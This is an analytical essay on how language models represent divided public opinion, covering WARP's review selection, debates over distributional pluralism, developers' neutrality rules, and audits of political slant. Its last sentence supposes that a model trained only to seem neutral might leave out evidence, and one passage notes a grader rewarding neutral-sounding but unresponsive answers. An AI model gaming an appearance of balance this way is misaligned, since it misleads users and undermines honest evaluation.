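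The same labels define both the target and the score, so a labelling error could affect both without showing up in the results. Thakur and colleagues checked this using Yelp reviewers' star ratings. Targets based on stars were on average 2.88 away from those based on the labels. By the triangle inequality, WARP's selections can be at most 2.76 + 2.88 = 5.64 from the star targets, while the most similar reviews must be at least 13.60 − 2.88 = 10.72 away. WARP therefore still reduces the distance by at least 47 percent. Stars are an imperfect check because they rate the whole stay, not just the breakfast.

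### Whether the answers improved

To test whether WARP's selections lead to better answers, Thakur and colleagues had a model write one answer from five reviews chosen by WARP and another from the five reviews most similar to the question. Five language models from different companies then judged which answer represented opinions more fairly, without knowing how the reviews had been chosen. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a preference that changed with the order counted as a tie. An answer won if at least three judges preferred it.

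WARP won 51 comparisons, lost 8 and tied 97, so it won 86 percent of the decided comparisons (those that weren't ties) but only 33 percent of all comparisons. With ten reviews instead of five, it won 28 of 29 decided comparisons on hotels but only slightly more than half on the seller forums, where few documents discussed the topic.

With five reviews, an existing method that spreads the selection across the sentiment scale, without aiming for a target distribution, did about as well as WARP. It won 54 comparisons and lost 7, or 89 percent of those decided. WARP's advantage over ordinary search may come mostly from including a variety of opinions, whatever their proportions.

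The proportions made more difference when the researchers told the judges the true shares and asked which answer reflected them better. WARP then won 34 percent of all comparisons, against 26 percent for the method without a target. When the researchers asked the judges to reward the number of different views, the gap narrowed to 38 against 35 percent. The better method therefore depends partly on whether readers need to know how common each view is or only that it exists.

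People might disagree with the five judges even where the judges agree with each other. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that language models' ratings of summaries of public opinion never correlated above 0.4 with human annotators' ratings. The best evidence from people comes from Agrawal and colleagues, who tested an earlier system that labelled the opinions in documents before the search. Five of the researchers' coworkers compared 48 pairs of answers and preferred that system's answer in 79 percent of them. But the researchers did not measure how common readers thought each view was after reading an answer.

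The model that writes the summary can also drop a minority view that the selection included. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested this on two questions by giving models 1,000 opinions at a time. Their summaries represented people who thought they were in the minority less well than everyone else, with a gap of up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for a question about tariffs. Having the model count the positive and negative reviews before it writes may help, but *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) found that this worked mainly for larger models that were also told to reason step by step. Counting alone made a small model's summaries less proportionate.

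### Reviewers and customers

WARP's target describes the people who wrote reviews. Thakur and colleagues call this target an input to the method, not a claim about the true population, and warn that matching a biased sample can give a summary "false authority".

People's experiences affect whether they choose to write a review. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, studied more than 280 million reviews on 25 platforms and found that people with extreme opinions were more likely to post one. Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, measured this effect directly using a hotel group's private guest satisfaction ratings. Of the guests the group had not asked for a review, 5 percent were very dissatisfied (a rating of 4 or less out of 10), compared with 10 percent of those who posted one anyway.

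If WARP took its target from those reviews, about two of the 20 it selected would come from very dissatisfied guests, though one would be enough to match their share in the survey. The survey is also an imperfect target, because only about 2 percent of invited guests responded and Karaman's figures exclude respondents who were not in the group's loyalty programme.

Collecting more reviews in the same way would not remove this bias, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the error that comes from who decides to write (Sterner, 2026, *Biases in online reputation systems*). Asking a random selection of customers for reviews helps more. In Karaman's data, such requests most affected guests with moderate experiences. This made the reviews more representative, but they still overstated average satisfaction.

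Fake reviews are also a problem because a seller who posts hundreds of them changes the target distribution, which WARP would then reproduce. A developer can instead use a target from a customer survey without changing the rest of the method, but this requires conducting the survey.

The target also has only one dimension. If guests complain about both cold water and crowding at the pool, a selection can have the right share of negative reviews but include no review that mentions the crowding. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (Marozzo and Iannicelli, 2026) addresses this by selecting reviews that match the whole collection on sentiment, emotion and topic at once. One version of the method measures the mismatch with KL divergence, which suits emotions and topics because they have no natural order.

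### Describing disagreement without taking a side

With WARP, the model can report guests' opinions instead of expressing its own. For example, it can answer that most guests liked the pool but about two in five found it too cold. Each user can then learn both views and roughly how common they are, whereas a model that gave one opinion per conversation would show each user only one view.

This design also avoids several problems with changing a model's answers. It requires no training, which could make the model worse at other tasks or at portraying other populations. The system doesn't randomly reassign tied answers to match a target, since it only chooses among reviews that people wrote. If users can see the selected reviews, they can check the summary against them. The target can change as new reviews arrive, without retraining the model.

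WARP needs documents that record people's opinions, and Thakur and colleagues tested it only on reviews and discussions of products and services. Using it for political opinions would require labeling texts by the position they take instead of their tone. WARP also leaves the model's own opinions unchanged, so it has no effect if a user asks whether the government should spend more on education and the model answers without searching for documents.

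## Should a model give each opinion as often as people hold it?

A chatbot that answers without searching for documents has no reviewers to quote, so a developer who wants it to reflect a divided public has to decide what it tells each user. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each opinion as often as people hold it. Wagner and Abend (2026) object to this approach in *Express Your Doubts*, using the example of whether the Earth is flat or round. Drawing on a 2022 survey of American adults, they describe a model that answers "round" 80 percent of the time, "flat" 10 percent of the time and "not sure" 10 percent of the time. The model matches the public, but in a tenth of conversations it confidently tells the user that the Earth is flat.

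They prefer a model that gives everyone the same answer, that most people believe the Earth is round and a noticeable minority believe it is flat despite the scientific evidence. Users learn just as much about the public from this answer, and it contains no false claims.

### Belief, truth and a description of belief

The example involves three different things: how many people believe a claim, how likely the claim is to be true, and an answer that describes what people believe. The table shows how they differ for the flat-earth question and for Pew's 2019 question about education spending.

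| | Is the Earth flat? | Should education spending be a top priority? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who say yes | About 10 percent | 54 percent |
| Probability that "yes" is true | Practically zero | No agreed fact to estimate |
| Answer that describes the spread | "About one in ten people think so, but the evidence shows it is round." | "Just over half of American adults said so, and 4 percent opposed any increase." |

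The share of people who hold a belief can be higher or lower than the probability that it is true. The share who believe the Earth is flat, for example, is much higher than the probability that it is. Wagner and Abend note that the share can also be too low if many people judge a question independently. Suppose each of 101 people has a 60 percent chance of being right. About 60 percent of them will give the right answer, but the chance that the majority is right is about 98 percent. If they all relied on the same misleading website, however, even a large majority could be wrong.

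Text from the internet is a worse guide to people's opinions than a poll, because people tend to write about what is unusual. Language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention the colour of yellow bananas. A well-designed survey avoids much of this problem, but it still measures only what people believe.

Drawing answers at random also makes a model less accurate on questions of fact. If the chance of rain is 70 percent every day, a forecaster who always predicts rain is right 70 percent of the time. One who predicts rain on a random 70 percent of days is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the time. Wagner and Abend suggest that this may help explain why post-trained models keep repeating one answer, since a model that always gives its best guess gives the same answer every time.

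### The case for matching

None of this counts against matching on questions that have no correct answer. Santurkar and colleagues point out that on such questions any response, even a refusal, conveys an opinion and can shape what the user believes. In a policy brief on the same work, they add that people may not notice this influence.

An invented example shows why proportions could matter. Suppose 60 percent of people support a policy, and each year one person in ten adopts whatever a chatbot tells them. If the chatbot always gives the majority view, support rises to 64 percent after one year and about 86 percent after ten. If it gives each view as often as the public holds it, support stays at 60 percent, because the people who adopt its answers split in the same proportions as everyone else. This stability is a drawback if opinion ought to change. For example, if 10 percent of people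 believed the earth was flat, a chatbot that matched the public would keep that share at 10 percent.

Matching could also limit a developer's power over what its users hear. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers' values can enter a model through ordinary technical choices, such as which texts count as good enough to train on. Some developers also want their models to lean a particular way. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a test before Sweden's 2026 election, in which six models wrote roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues. The models favoured no single party and were mostly near the middle of Swedish politics, but Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, differed markedly on migration, crime and gender. One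 of the researchers noted that Musk has said he wants the model to be closer to his own views.

*AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by a political scientist who studies chatbots' slant, warns that until better tools exist, technology executives effectively decide their models' ideological direction. Outsiders could check a model against a published poll, but the developer would still have influence through its choice of population and questions. OpenAI, by contrast, asked over 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave and used their answers to change some of its rules, rather than to set how often a model gives each opinion.

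The case for giving each opinion as often as people hold it is strongest in simulation. A researcher trying out a survey on simulated Americans needs a tenth of them to say that the Earth is flat, because about a tenth of real Americans do. Wagner and Abend criticise Meister and colleagues' benchmark for assuming that a model's answers ought to vary as people's do. That assumption is correct for a simulated survey, because the researcher reads all the answers together and knows that they describe what people believe.

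### One user, one opinion

A chatbot user usually sees only one answer. Wagner and Abend stress that this is a problem even if every opinion is legitimate, because a single sampled answer hides the variety it is supposed to represent. The answer may even dismiss people who disagree as brainwashed. If 4 percent of people hold a view, a user would have to ask about 17 times, in separate conversations, to have a 50 percent chance of hearing it.

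A defender of matching could reply that a friend also gives only one opinion, and that society stays varied as long as different people hear different opinions. But people know that a friend speaks for one person, and many expect a chatbot to have weighed the alternatives. The model could solve this by adding, for example, that 4 percent of people hold the view it gives. It would then be describing the spread of opinion, though, and would have little reason to draw an opinion at random.

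The reply works better for requests where the model can give only one answer. If thousands of book clubs ask a chatbot to pick their next novel, varied picks are better for readers and authors than the same novel every time, and they mislead nobody about a contested issue.

### Common views and hateful ones

A model that matches a population's opinions gives the most common views most often, which Sorensen and colleagues count as a limitation. Wagner and Abend reply that this worry arguably puts diversity ahead of accuracy. Matching also helps minority groups compared with always giving the majority's view, because a view held by 10 percent of the public is given 10 percent of the time instead of never.

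Hateful views are a harder case. Suppose 15 percent of a population want to keep an ethnic group out of their neighbourhood, while 50 percent hold one acceptable view and 35 percent hold another. A matched model would argue for exclusion in 15 percent of conversations. Santurkar and colleagues, whose OpinionQA score rises with this kind of agreement, give matching racist views as an example of alignment that might not be desirable. They also warn that an exact match with the American public may be the wrong goal, although they don't want models to represent only a niche set of opinions either. They think the right balance depends on the application.

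The obvious remedy is to remove the hateful view and rescale the other two to 59 and 41 percent. The model then no longer matches the public, and someone has to decide which views to remove, which returns to the developer some of the power that matching was meant to limit. A sensible developer would probably accept these drawbacks for a public chatbot, but not for a simulation. A researcher studying housing discrimination needs the 15 percent who hold the hateful view, because leaving them out of a simulated population would make it look as if the problem doesn't exist.

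Describing the spread of opinions is easier to reconcile with a ban on hate speech. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, a model must never produce content that demeans a protected group, but it may discuss such content in an analytical context. A model could therefore tell a user that 15 percent of people favour excluding such a group without arguing for that view.

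### Two people, two answers

Suppose a brother and sister each ask a chatbot whether to move their father into a care home, and people split 60 to 40 on cases like his. A model that matches this split gives the siblings different advice with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 percent. Neither of them did anything to cause the difference, and neither could tell from the answer that the model had in effect chosen it at random.

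Human advisers also disagree, which is why people often ask for a second opinion. But two doctors who disagree can each explain what led them to their view, while the siblings got different advice only because of a random number. A developer could fix the draw for each person, so that the same person always hears the same side. The model would then stop contradicting itself to that person, but they would never hear the other side, and the siblings would still get different advice.

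When asked for voting advice, a major chatbot is currently far from matching voters' opinions. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026), published on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, describes an audit in the last days before the American midterm elections. In five states, 160 people put the same questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the partisan slant of every answer and found an outright endorsement of a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. A model that matched the voters would endorse a candidate every time. In a state that splits 52 to 48, it would recommend opposing candidates to two neighbours about half the time.

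### Limiting the method to questions of value

Defenders of matching can avoid the flat-earth objection by limiting the method to contested questions of value. The *Model Spec* already separates these from other questions. On factual questions, the model should favour the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally set out the laws, norms and cultural views without taking a side. On fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, it should say clearly that they are wrong. A developer could apply matching only to questions like euthanasia, so no poll could lead the model to defend slavery or a flat Earth.

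But many questions mix facts and values. Whether schools should require measles vaccination depends partly on how far the state may overrule parents and partly on how well the vaccine works. Some opponents accept the evidence on the vaccine, and others reject it. If the model draws "no" and gives opponents' common reasons, it may assert something false. The developer would have to check the facts in each answer as well as sort the questions.

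Limiting the method this way resolves the objection about false claims but not the others. Two siblings can still get opposite advice, and each user still sees only one side of a divided public.

### Training a model to give several views

The main alternative is for every answer to contain several views, as under Overton pluralism. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train small models to do this without a special prompt. Their training questions describe social situations, each with at least five different perspectives that a language model wrote and people reviewed. For each question, the model being trained lists its own perspectives and then summarises them for the user. Its reward has three parts:

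- **Coverage** is the share of the reference perspectives that the model's list matches.
- **Uniqueness** is the number of distinct perspectives in the list divided by its length.
- **Format** is a small bonus for following a fixed layout, which makes the list easier to score.

Suppose the references contain five perspectives and the model lists four. Three of the model's perspectives match different reference perspectives, and the fourth repeats one of those three. Coverage is then 3/5 and uniqueness is 3/4.

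The matching uses embeddings, which can make texts seem similar because they share wording. In early versions, several of the model's sentences often matched the same reference because they repeated words from the question. Fu and colleagues retrained the embeddings on examples of matching and non-matching perspectives, hid common words that came from the question, and allowed each reference to match only once.

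They tested the results on 2,000 questions, using a separate program that judges whether one text implies another. The table shows the average score, out of 100, for covering the reference perspectives.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit request for several views | 19.5 | 16.6 |
| Explicit request for several views | 24.1 | 27.2 |
| After training, no explicit request | 43.9 | 46.7 |

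Training therefore worked much better than asking. The trained 3B model also beat a general model with 20 billion parameters by 37 percent on the researchers' accuracy measure. But its average score fell from 54.6 on questions with five reference perspectives to 42.3 on questions with ten, so even the trained model covers widely debated questions less well. Because a language model wrote the references, any view it overlooked would not count as missing.

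Coverage also doesn't depend on how many people hold each view. On the education question, 88 percent of Americans hold one of the two most common positions, and 12 percent hold one of the two rarest. An answer that presents only one of these pairs covers half of the four positions, whichever pair it is. An answer that gives all four positions equal space has full coverage, although it may leave the user thinking that opposition to any increase is common.

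Stating the shares would fix this, as WARP does with hotel reviews. The model would then need accurate shares, and models' estimates are still rough. Wagner and Abend concede that the probabilities models state are often inaccurate, but reply that better models can correct this, whereas a model that samples perfectly still hides most of the spread from each user. A developer could also take the shares from a poll, or use vague terms such as "most" and "a small minority" where no poll exists.

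A developer who rejects random opinions can still use the methods for matching distributions. The model gives every user the distribution of opinions instead of one opinion drawn from it. The target is the same poll, and W1 or total variation can still measure the error.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asks its models to express opinions at the rates found in polls. OpenAI's *Model Spec* comes closest. On topics with several perspectives, the model should present the strongest arguments for each position and give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". This rule covers how much space each position gets within one answer, not how often the model gives different answers. The rule also doesn't include a way to weigh acceptance against evidence when they conflict, as they do when a popular belief is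 false.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users can override the default of objectivity only with an explicit instruction, so that hints about a user's politics don't shift the model's stance. OpenAI also argues that more intelligent models will still need public rules, because intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. It acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the rules.

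Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) instead calls for its model, Claude, to treat different political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". Anthropic tests this with pairs of opposing requests. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of a request to explain why the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, paired with a request to explain why it weakens it. A model does badly if it writes a long defence of one side and a single sentence for the other. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96 percent.

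Anthropic's test resembles demographic parity for the people asking, because it compares how well the model serves users on opposite sides, regardless of public opinion. If 90 percent of people support a law, Anthropic's test still requires equally good essays for and against it, while OpenAI's rule allows a general overview to give the opponents less space. The two are compatible because Anthropic's test applies when a user asks for one side's case, and OpenAI's rule applies when a user asks about the whole debate.

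The scores depend on which model grades the responses. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares its usual grader, a Claude model, with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 250 prompts. The results differed most for Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

OpenAI's own test of political bias, from October 2025, has a different weakness. According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, the test checks whether the model presents opinions as its own, amplifies a user's emotional language or covers only one side, but OpenAI never defines bias. OpenAI and Anthropic also have commercial and political reasons to look neutral. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised an earlier version of its results while the Trump administration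 was campaigning against what it calls "woke AI".

Outside audits can partly check whether models follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 79 percent. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions but worse at avoiding political manipulation. Both companies have since replaced these models.

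### How users judge slant

People may see slant where a developer's test finds none. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed Americans pairs of anonymous answers from 24 models to 30 political questions and asked which way the answers leaned. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) summarises 180,126 ratings by 10,007 people. Both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to Stanford's business school, where Hall works, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

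OpenAI responded that it aims for neutrality. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, the researchers replied that they had measured how the answers look to users, not what the companies intend. Their result does not necessarily contradict the Swedish test, which placed most models near the political middle. The Swedish researchers compared models' texts with parties' positions instead of asking readers, and a position in the middle of Swedish politics may look left-wing to an American. Whether a model is judged neutral therefore depends on which population is chosen.

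The American researchers also told models to be neutral. This clearly reduced the slant people saw, especially among Republicans, and made users more satisfied with the answers. This result is the most direct evidence here that users prefer balance within an answer, and it counts against drawing one opinion at random. The study did not include a model that matched the public, but most of such a model's answers on a divisive issue would take a side. Users would judge the answer they received and could not know that other people's answers balanced it.

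But user ratings can't replace a check on accuracy. Someone who believes the Earth is flat would probably find Wagner and Abend's preferred answer slanted, and a model trained only to seem neutral might learn to leave out the evidence.
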